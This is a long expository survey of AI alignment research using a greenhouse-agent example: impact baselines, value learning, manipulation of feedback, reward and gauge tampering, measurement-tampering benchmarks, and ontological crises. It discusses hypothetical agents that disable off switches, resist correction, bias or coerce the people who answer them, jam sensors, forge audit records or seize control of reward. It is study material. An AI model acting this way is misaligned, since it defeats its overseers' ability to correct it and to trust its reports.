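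Another test let the agent disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled it. Agents penalized for both losing and gaining options did not, but that penalty also discourages improvements.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline has a fault that did not show up in any of these grids. It treats whatever would happen next as acceptable, even when the agent has arranged for something terrible to happen. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

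*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a worse case. A driving agent accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The impact measure penalizes the agent for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the agent is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so stopping doesn't reduce the penalty and may even add to it. Similarly, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it behind it.

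Undoing one's own effects is bad when the effect was the point of the task, as with the rescued vase, and good when it was a by-product, as with the open door. Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the reward to distinguish the two cases. If the agent earns its reward for every step at which the vase is whole, and not just once for lifting it, it loses the reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

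An anchored utility function that counts living plants already works like this. Suppose 10 seedlings would live if the agent did nothing and 80 would live if it tended them. The agent's score is the number of living plants minus a penalty of μd, where d is the difference between that number and 10. Tending the seedlings scores 80 − 70μ, and doing nothing scores 10. When μ is below 1, the agent tends the seedlings and has no reason to kill them afterwards. When μ is above 1, it does nothing. By contrast, an agent that received a one-time reward of 80 for a successful harvest could collect the reward and then let 70 plants die to escape the penalty.

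Armstrong noticed another problem. An agent with a stepwise penalty may accept a loss to restrict its own later choices. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he traces this to penalties that are calculated from the best policies available to the agent, rather than to resetting the baseline at each step. One such penalty is attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

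### A world without the agent

Armstrong began working on baselines before these experiments, with much more powerful agents in mind. *The mathematics of reduced impact* starts from the idea that once a superintelligent agent exists, its goals are the most important fact about the future. If it wants to fill the universe with smiley faces, it hardly matters who becomes the next president. An agent has reduced impact if knowing that it exists helps us little in predicting what will happen.

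Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's goal as U = u − μR. The task utility u has an upper limit that is easy to approach, so the agent can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain. The penalty R has no such limit. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the agent on. To make this a real possibility, they propose sending the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and R measures how much the probable future given X differs from the probable future given not-X.

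The comparison uses probabilities because the two worlds will always differ in detail. If the agent serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this swings a close election, the effect is large, but it shouldn't count because nobody could have predicted it. One way to calculate R is to describe the world by billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Another measure is how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the agent had been running.

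Such an agent might do nothing at all, because even the news that it had succeeded would change the future. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering μ until the agent acts is risky, because a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take it straight past useful work into dangerous behaviour. They prefer to exempt the desired effect from the penalty. In one scheme, two agents aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact. Neither agent has a reason to do anything but supply its correct coordinate, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either agent can tell that the other is running.

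Readers of an earlier version, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), worried that an agent that has to make one paperclip without changing the future might make it and then carefully take over the world to ensure that nobody finds out. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on what the agent itself can detect, so the agent would notice the takeover even if people didn't. One critic answered that the agent could accept a difference it noticed, as long as R was small. The dispute depends on whether R weighs a takeover as heavily as people would, and nobody has produced a formula that is certain to do so.

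The agent also calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates. One commenter pointed out that it could alter the part of itself that makes them, so that every probability came out as zero, and then do as it liked. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that if R were defined as something like "the output of that box over there", the agent would have a reason to tamper with the box. They reply that an agent committed to low impact should want its future versions to share the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring, so the penalty itself also needs to be anchored.

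### Low impact and false success

A baseline can even make a substitute more attractive. For example, the agent that maximises its camera count could also receive a penalty of μ for each plant by which the outcome differs from a baseline. The greenhouse starts with 100 seedlings, of which 10 would survive if the agent did nothing.

| What the penalty compares | Tend the seedlings | Play the recording |
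|---|---:|---:|
| Living plants now and living plants had the agent done nothing | 80 − 70μ | 100 |
| Living plants now and living plants at the start | 80 − 20μ | 100 − 90μ |
| Camera count now and camera count at the start | 80 − 20μ | 100 |

In the first row, the recording is the ideal low-impact plan because it leaves the greenhouse exactly as it would have been if neglected. Raising μ only increases the recording's advantage over the other plans. An agent that values plants anywhere has the same reason to prefer a simulated greenhouse, which disturbs almost nothing outside the computer.

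In the second row, the agent tends the seedlings once μ exceeds 2/7, because the penalty counts living plants. The third row has the same baseline date, but its penalty counts camera images, so the agent chooses the recording at any value of μ. Even in the second row, the penalty is the same for each extra plant that sprouts on its own as for each plant that dies, so the agent isn't aiming for a thriving greenhouse.

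## Learning from signals what the utility refers to

A penalty that counts living plants and a utility function that rewards them both need a definition of a living plant. Designers can seldom write one that fits a model the agent has yet to learn, and for a goal like making people happy they can hardly write a definition at all. The agent could instead infer what to value from rewards, corrections or plain statements. But these all reach the agent as signals, and an anchored utility function is supposed to depend on the world, not on the signals.

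### Statements as evidence about a goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that an agent should treat its programmers' statements as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself. He called this external reference semantics. The goal lies outside the agent, and the agent's current description of it is a hypothesis that may be wrong or incomplete. He contrasted this with two other ways of representing a goal, which the greenhouse agent can illustrate.

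| What the agent tries to produce | Rewriting "plant" to include pots | A correction from the programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever its stored definition says | Counts as success | Welcome if it makes the goal easier |
| The things its present definition describes | Counts as failure | Unwelcome |
| The things its definition was meant to describe | Counts as failure | Welcome as information |

An agent in the second row is certain of its goals and, like the realistic agent, resists correction. An agent that is unsure of its goals has a reason to let the programmers speak, since they probably know something it doesn't.

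Yudkowsky works through the inference with 100,000 possible worlds. The agent is considering some action that it thinks is 90% likely to be good.

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worlds where the action is good | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where the action is bad | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Probability that it is good | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

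One remark from the programmer almost settles the question. Even silence is weak evidence that an action is good, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad one.

The same uncertainty gives the agent a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the agent's description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. In most decisions, doubt about the description lowers every plan's chance by the same factor, so it doesn't change which plan is best. But it counts against a plan that would cut the agent off from its programmers, because that plan gives up the chance to correct the description.

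Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough to get this behaviour. Yudkowsky warns that if the probabilities just rise when someone presses a button, the supposed goals will probably turn out to be proxies for the button press. The agent also needs a model of why people say what they say. A programmer's approving remark is informative because her knowledge of the goal caused her to make it. If the agent had rewired her brain to make her approve, it would learn nothing about the goal from the remark.

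The agent can also trust its programmers only so far, because it learned from them that they are reliable. If it has independent reason to think there is a 0.2% chance that they overstate their confidence in everything, no assurance from them will raise its confidence above 99.8%.

Yudkowsky calls anything that helps to produce the programmers' judgements a "shaper", such as a belief that all people matter equally. An agent that learns the shapers can predict judgements nobody has made yet, and can set aside judgements that rest on a factual error. His "anchors" mark judgements whose reasons the programmer can't fully state. Suppose a gardener tells the agent not to put seedlings by the east door, and mentions draughts, but suspects she has other reasons too. If the agent finds no draughts, it should look for her other reasons before it moves any seedlings there.

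This use of "anchor" differs from the one in "anchored utility function", because Yudkowsky's anchor tells the agent to find a standard that nobody has yet written down. The two are still similar in that his anchor refers to what was happening in the programmer's mind when she made the judgement, which nothing the agent does later can change. The proposal is a design sketch with no working system or proof, and he expected that an agent would need to be highly intelligent to reason usefully about shapers.

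### Value learning

Daniel Dewey put forward a more formal version in 2011, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. As Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, a value-learning agent tries to improve the state of the world according to a true utility function that it doesn't know and has to learn from its observations. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an action a for such an agent as, in slightly simplified notation,

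V(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ P(u | w) × u(w)

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, given the evidence e and the action. The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions u, each weighted by its probability of being the correct one in that world. If the greenhouse agent thinks there is a 70% chance that people want living plants and a 30% chance that they want flowering ones, a plan that yields 80 living plants, 20 of them in flower, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. A plan that yields 60 living plants, 50 of them in flower, has an expected utility of 57.

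For such an agent, the anchor fixes a rule for inferring what is good rather than a finished list of good things. The designer settles in advance how evidence should change the weights, and the agent's current evidence then determines what they are. The approach therefore depends on P(u | w), and Everitt and Hutter complain that Dewey's suggestions about it, like several others, were speculative or vague.

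### Asking only the convenient questions

An agent that learns from answers can influence the answers it gets. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The agent might question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, bribe or threaten someone, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

His main example is named after "Cake or Death", a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that it should make cakes and 0.5 to the hypothesis that it should cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which hypothesis is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Whether it asks depends on how it evaluates asking.

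| How the agent evaluates asking | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---:|---:|
| By its present even odds | 1 | **1.5** |
| By what it will believe after the answer | **2** | 1.5 |
| By what it will believe, when it already expects to hear "cake" | 1 | **1.5** |

In the first row, the agent halves the value of whatever it will do after the answer, because it still assigns a probability of only one half to the goal it will then serve. This gives it the same motive to avoid new values as the realistic agent that refuses correction. In the second row, the agent uses the formula for V(a), which avoids this mistake, so it asks. In the third row, it uses the same formula but can predict the answer, and it prefers to stay ignorant so that it can keep giving deaths half the weight.

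Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to end up giving to any utility function:

E[P(u) after action a] = P(u) now

An agent that obeys the rule and expects to hear "cake" must already believe the answer is cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. It can still learn when it doesn't know the answer, because asking moves its probability of cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, though the average is still 0.5.

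Armstrong also requires that the agent's expected probabilities stay the same conditional on each further fact, such as "cakes are easy". Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects that if it asks which is right, it will be told "the hard one". Asking leaves cake and death equally likely overall, so it satisfies the rule without this condition, but it lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids asking. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to design an agent that meets the condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

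He also offers a cruder design, which compensates the agent whenever its utility function changes, much as Holtman's later design does for the stop button. The agent then neither seeks nor avoids the change. But it will also give up anything it will value after the change for the slightest gain before it.

According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, when several agents learn from human feedback in the same environment, they may have reason to manipulate one another's reward functions to change how the others behave.

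### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter turned Armstrong's principle into a test that an agent can apply to its own actions. In their model, the agent's action leads to a state s, and a person with the true utility function looks at s and issues the reward that function assigns to it. The agent sees only a reward r, which differs from the issued reward if the agent has tampered with its sensor.

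The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B describes what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) the probability of then observing reward r. C describes what is valuable: C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the resulting probability that state s deserves reward r. Three kinds of agent value an action at

Reward agent: Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

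Utility agent: Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

Value learner: Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

The reward agent is the familiar one that tampers with its sensor. The utility agent is Hibbard's, and someone has to write its utility function u. The value learner treats the reward as evidence about u and evaluates the state using what it has learned.

This value learner behaves exactly like the reward agent. After observing reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that give s a utility of r, so the formula always equals the expected reward.

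Everitt and Hutter illustrate the fault with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. Under both hypotheses, the neutral position is worth 0.

| Action | Value learner | Value learner with the consistency constraint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | **0** |
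| Lose, sensor intact | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | **1** | Not allowed |

By jamming its sensor and losing, the value learner ensures that its evidence will favour the less likely hypothesis. It is arranging to be convinced of a utility function that is easier to satisfy than the true one, rather than simply ignoring the true one.

The constraint in the last column allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. The agent must expect to see each reward with the same probability it assigns to the state deserving that reward. With the jammed sensor, the agent is certain to see a 1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves a 1, so the constraint forbids the action.

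Bayes' theorem gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). For any permitted action, the B(r | s) in the value learner's formula cancels the C(r | s) in this denominator. Summing over r then leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward has disappeared, as it does for the utility agent, and the agent can no longer gain by choosing its evidence, though it still learns from the evidence that arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a refrigerator for milk, where you learn from what you see inside, not from your decision to look.

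An agent that maximised this last formula directly over several steps would judge the future by its present C and so have a reason to stop learning, as in the first row of the cake example. The constrained agent avoids this because it values each outcome by what it will believe after the reward arrives.

The result depends on several assumptions:

1. B and C agree in every state where the sensor is intact.
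2. At least one available action passes the test.
3. The sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately corrupts it.
4. The agent takes a single action and receives a single reward.

The third assumption excludes the case where somebody else has installed a recording. The open problems Everitt and Hutter list include the extension to many steps and how well the method works when B and C agree only roughly, as they would in any real machine.

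The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the agent's beliefs about its sensors inside an opaque model. The designer does need a few states in which the sensor is known to be sound, to work out C from B. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The reward agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum of 3, while the constrained agent could usually choose only states in which the sensor was accurate. With so few states, the simulation mainly confirms the algebra.

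### The world or the gauge

All these learners assume that the candidate utility functions are about the world. Everitt and Hutter note that some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion, for instance by valuing a high sensor reading. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) centre their objection on this possibility in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, arguing that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

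Suppose the greenhouse camera displays its count on a gauge, and the agent receives that number as its reward. So far the gauge has always been accurate. "The reward tracks living plants" and "the reward tracks the number on the gauge" therefore fit all the agent's data equally well. The argument runs:

1. The agent learns what to value only from its rewards.
2. In all its past data, the number of plants and the number on the gauge were the same.
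3. The agent gives some probability to each hypothesis.
4. It can raise the number on the gauge without raising plants, and by enough to outweigh the plants it would lose if the other hypothesis is true.
5. It chooses the plan with the highest expected value.

So the agent will tamper with the gauge. The fourth premise depends on the numbers. With even odds on the two hypotheses, the plans compare as follows.

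| Plan | If plants matter | If the gauge matters | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tend the seedlings | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Make the gauge show 100 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Make the gauge show a million | 10 | 1,000,000 | 500,005 |

The agent tends its seedlings if its gauge can show at most 100, because it has too much to lose if plants are what matters, but it tampers if the gauge can show a million. In general, if the gauge hypothesis has probability p, the agent tampers when the gauge can show more than 10 + 70/p. This threshold is 150 at even odds, and 7,010 if the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the gauge matters.

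Capping the gauge at 100 helps a good deal, since the agent then tampers only if it is more than 78% sure that the gauge is what matters. But the cap protects less when tampering takes little time. If the agent could install the recording quickly and still raise 75 plants, it would do so if it were more than 20% sure.

An experiment would not show that the plants are what matters. If the agent played the recording for a day, the gauge would show 100 and a reward of 100 would arrive, as the gauge hypothesis predicts. The agent could keep the plant hypothesis only by regarding that reward as false, and no later reward could confirm that it was. This is why Cohen and colleagues claim that "no observation can refute" the idea that the sending of the reward was what mattered.

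More careful judges would not help either. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* describes a reward function that rates each camera image as an idealised person would after long reflection. Different states of the world can produce the same image, so even that person couldn't say whether a completely black image is good or bad.

Everitt and Hutter's constraint gives some protection. If the agent thinks plants and the gauge are equally likely to be what matters, it is certain that the recording will produce a reading of 100 but gives only a 50% chance that the resulting state deserves 100, so the constraint rules out the recording. However, the constraint allows the recording if the agent is already certain that the gauge is what matters, and honest readings can't reduce that certainty. The protection therefore comes from the probability the designer initially gave to plants being what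 matters.

An agent that values the gauge also has an incentive to gain "arbitrary 'power'" so that it can control the supply of reward, according to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Besides the ambiguity, that conclusion requires that the agent always find further effort to guard its gauge worthwhile and that people be unable to stop it.

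### What could break the tie

The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses, among other criticisms, the objection that a trained system may not pursue reward. In most reinforcement learning, the reward is used to adjust the system's internal settings so that it repeats whatever it did before a high reward. The system need not contain any hypothesis about where rewards come from. If tending seedlings earned the reward during training, the trained system may tend seedlings without trying to affect the gauges.

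This is a good reason to doubt that every reinforcement learner will tamper. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that plans towards a goal it has inferred, and many trained systems don't work that way. But the objection doesn't supply an anchor. If the training data fit both goals, something other than the data determines which one the system acquires, and the designer can't infer which one from its good behaviour in training.

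Another way to break the tie is to give the agent better prior beliefs. Yudkowsky argued that an agent would find it strange to define its goal as "what the programmers say", because the goal would have to change the moment someone spoke and would not exist before then. An agent that looks for simple explanations should suppose that the programmers' many instructions have a common cause, which favours a goal behind the statements. This helps less with a gauge, because "the number on the gauge" is also a simple common cause of the rewards, and arguably a simpler one than living plants.

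Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches and explain their main concerns with each. The greenhouse gives an idea of what each could contribute.

- Myopia means caring only about the near future. A myopic agent wouldn't spend a month gaining control of the camera, but it might still play a recording that was ready to hand.
- Imitation learning copies what people do. A copy of an honest gardener doesn't play recordings, but it has no reason to garden better than she does.
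- Quantilization picks at random from the better plans in a trusted set, instead of always taking the best. It makes a rare exploit unlikely without ruling it out.
- Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An agent that judged plans by their worst case would compare 80 for tending with 10 for tampering, however high the gauge could go. The difficulty is that almost any useful plan looks terrible under some hypothesis.
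- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from people's behaviour. Everitt and Hutter point out that its simplest versions leave the agent free to manipulate the evidence, and a gardener who checks the gauge every morning might seem to value the gauge.

Risk aversion is the most directly relevant of the five to the argument, because it keeps the agent from deciding to tamper on the basis of a small probability and a huge number. The others mostly limit how far the agent can act on a mistaken goal, and none of the five helps the agent identify the right goal.

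### Detecting tampered measurements

Designers might also look for the answer inside the model that predicts the signals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that learns to predict what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the images correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering, so the problem is to extract that knowledge.

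*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing methods of doing this. Each text describes a series of events and comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur, which is called a "fake positive". A method has to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that recognises the outcome, without using the true answers for the untrusted part.

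The division into two parts imitates a plausible way of training an agent. The agent first learns by copying people, while its overseers understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. It then learns by trial and error, and its overseers can no longer rule tampering out. The trusted part also reproduces the problem of the gauge, because "the outcome occurred" and "all the measurements indicate that it occurred" agree on every trusted example. A model trained only on those examples may learn either.

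In one of the sets, each text is a short computer program about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each take several actions. Three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest is, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, an equally hard rock passes the hardness test, and the protector has altered the vault so that it reports the right shine and description. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, which include 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones.

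Another set contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI earns the money, and in others it forges the website and the records. Roger and colleagues made the task harder by including stories in which the AI uses hacking or forgery to make a real profit, so that a detector can't simply look for dishonesty. In a third set, which is artificial by design, the task is to tell whether a passage met a condition or only shows the signs of having met it.

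Roger and colleagues score a method by how often it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. This measure is more suitable than the share of correct labels, because a detector that called every positive in the untrusted diamond programs real would be right 80% of the time but catch no fakes. The methods they introduced beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance, which they estimated by training a model on the true answers.

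They also give informal reasons to think that tampering has a recognisable structure. A diamond in the vault explains all three positive measurements at once, whereas faking them may require a separate trick for each. A designer can make this difference more likely by choosing measurements that are hard to fake together. Much of the difference disappears if a forger finds one trick that fakes them all, such as replacing the vault with an imitation.

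The test is easier than the real problem in at least one respect. Roger and colleagues produced the mismatches between measurements and outcomes themselves, without training an agent to tamper, so none of the fake positives in the data come from a system that had learned to get past a detector. The stories have another weakness. GPT-4 supplies both the auditor's findings and the supposed truth, so a detector could score well by predicting GPT-4's answer about whether the AI made its profit.

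## Keeping the reference when the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can lose track of its goal even if its sensors work and nobody has tampered with its utility function. A designer writes the utility function in the terms of the agent's first world model. If the agent keeps learning, it may replace that model with one in which those terms have no clear meaning. The agent can then no longer tell which outcomes its utility function describes.

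Suppose the greenhouse agent starts with a model in which each pot either holds a plant or is empty, and U₀ counts the pots that hold plants. The agent then learns biology. Its new model contains cells, genes and lines of descent, and the green growth around it includes tomato seedlings, mosses and films of algae. The model has no clear boundary between plants and other growth. The agent can tend its seedlings so that 80 live, or it can let all but 10 die and grow algae in 1,000 jars. If each jar counts as a fraction w of a plant, the second plan scores 10 + 1,000w, which is more than 80 whenever w is above 0.07. The agent's choice therefore depends on how it counts algae, a borderline case that its designer never considered.

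### Translating the utility function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave this problem its name. An ontology here is the set of things a model contains. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its utility function is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

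A utility function over observations, like AIXI's, avoids the crisis because the possible observations are the same in every model. De Blanc wants the utility function to refer to the world, so he looks for a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

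The translation is a function φ that matches each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over the states z of the old one. The new state's utility is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(z | s) × U₀(z)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models are structured, and not on what anyone calls their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. To find such a function, he introduces a second one, φ⁻¹, which translates from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. He chooses the pair that minimises

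Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they agree. The first term takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It then compares this with what the new model predicts directly. The second term compares the observations that the two models lead the agent to expect, and the last two terms repeat both comparisons in the other direction. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the observation terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows his description in words.)

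He tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run 10 times from random starting points, matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the second new square to the second old one, and the fourth to the third. The middle square has no counterpart, so φ maps it to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, which is the intuitive answer.

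This is an easy test, because the right end looks different from every other square. A utility function over observations would have given the same answer without any translation. The test is harder if the goal is to stand in the second of the four squares, which looks just like the third. The method then assigns a utility of 1 to the second square in the new model and about 0.5 to the middle square, though nobody decided that the middle square was half as good.

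Repeated translation makes the blurring worse. If the agent switches to five squares and back to four, de Blanc's matrices leave the second square with a utility of 0.85 and give its neighbour 0.14. After five such round trips, the figures are about 0.57 and 0.40. An agent can avoid this drift by keeping O₀ and always translating directly from it. De Blanc suggests a similar approach. Before anyone turned the agent on, the programmer would specify utilities in one model, and a program would translate them into every other model the agent might adopt. The anchor would then include the translation rule as well as the original function, but the programmer would have to describe the whole family of possible models in advance.

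De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't yet cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. He hopes that studying how people reinterpret their own values will suggest something better.

Another limitation is that the gardener's reasons for wanting plants don't affect w. A jar of algae behaves like a plant in some ways, since it looks green to the camera and grows in the light, and like an empty pot in others. The quantity that φ minimises measures only how well each model predicts the other, so w is set to whatever value helps prediction. If the jars come out as evenly split as the middle square did, the algae plan scores 510 and the agent abandons its seedlings.

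### Values that depend on hidden variables

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people have the same difficulty with their own values. Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent with a world model of variables linked by cause and effect. Most of these variables, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are hidden, and they include nearly everything people value. For example, someone who pays to have her name etched on a plaque on a departing spacecraft wants the name to be there, even though she will never find out whether it is.

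A hidden variable in someone's model may have no counterpart outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine serving her should do. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables a person values, and to say what "correspond" means. A machine that uses the person's model may predict badly, but her values may be undefined in a better model.

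Wentworth doesn't think every concept has the same problem as "ghost". "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern, because it is useful for prediction. "Plant" probably refers to such a pattern too, but the pattern is clearest for typical plants and least clear for the borderline cases that the greenhouse agent has to judge.

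A commenter objects that an advanced AI will understand what people mean by their words, so the matching will happen without extra work. Wentworth answers that a machine trained to get a button pressed could know exactly what its user means when she asks for a fusion generator and still give her a design whose side effects she won't notice until she has pressed the button. The machine's model contains the right variable, but its designers haven't found that variable and made it the goal.

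He also expects that a general method of matching variables is possible if it can report failure when there is no match. Applied to the algae, such a method might return no value for w. A cautious designer could then tell the agent to count only clear matches, and the agent would tend its seedlings. This improves on splitting the difference, but it only works if the method recognises the algae as a doubtful case. Wentworth concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle the failures.

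### Keeping the original vocabulary

A stricter designer might forbid translation altogether. The agent could build any model to make predictions, but it could assign value only in its original terms. The meaning of those terms could not drift, because the agent would not replace them.

The problem arises when the agent has to score a prediction. If its best model predicts a certain arrangement of cells, the agent must still decide how many plants that arrangement contains, which is the translation problem again. It could avoid this by making its predictions in the original vocabulary too, but its first model contained only full and empty pots, so with that model it could not foresee a fungal blight. The original terms may also have sharp boundaries in the wrong places. If the original model classified anything green that grows when watered as a plant, then w is 1, and the algae plan scores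 higher, 1,010 to 80.

Demski, replying to Wentworth, gives a better argument for staying with the original point of view. Suppose an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't trust that belief. Even if the AI has a perfect copy of her utility function, it will make plans she has reason to distrust. So from her position, an AI that serves her should start from her beliefs as well as her values. It loses nothing by doing so, because if the evidence would lead her to accept the first AI's model, an AI that starts from her beliefs will accept it too.

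He means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not their actual beliefs, which are often irrational. He applies the same standard to concepts that fail. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and they approve of some ways of coping with the discovery more than others. Demski wants the AI to learn the ways they approve of. In the greenhouse, the agent would treat algae as the gardener would want it to if she learned the same biology. The anchor would be her way of revising her concepts rather than her first definition, much as Yudkowsky's external reference was to the thing a definition was meant to describe. The agent still has to find out how she would revise her concepts, and she may never have had to work that out herself.

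### Pointing to something by its history

A designer could also avoid categories by referring to particular things in the past. U₀ could count "the seedlings on these benches on the first day, and their descendants". Algae don't descend from tomato seedlings, so w is 0. But a vat of cells cultured from one leaf does descend from a seedling, and the agent would need to know how many descendants it contains. The agent can't work that out from ancestry alone, because the number also depends on what counts as one living plant.

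Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses history to refer to a person's judgement instead of to plants. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give the mathematical version. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer stores a long string of data called the question, and a user then has some time in which to write an answer. The AI's goal is to follow the answer she would have written if the stored string had been something else, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's actions. The formula defines that answer in four steps:

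1. Consider every hypothesis about how the universe began and how it develops, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. Within each, look for the question. This takes a pair of programs, one that separates a state of the world into the string and everything else, and one that puts the parts back together. Simpler and faster pairs count for more.
3. Put a different string of the same length in its place, and let the altered world run forward.
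4. Find the answer in that world's future and read it as a formula that gives each possible action a score.

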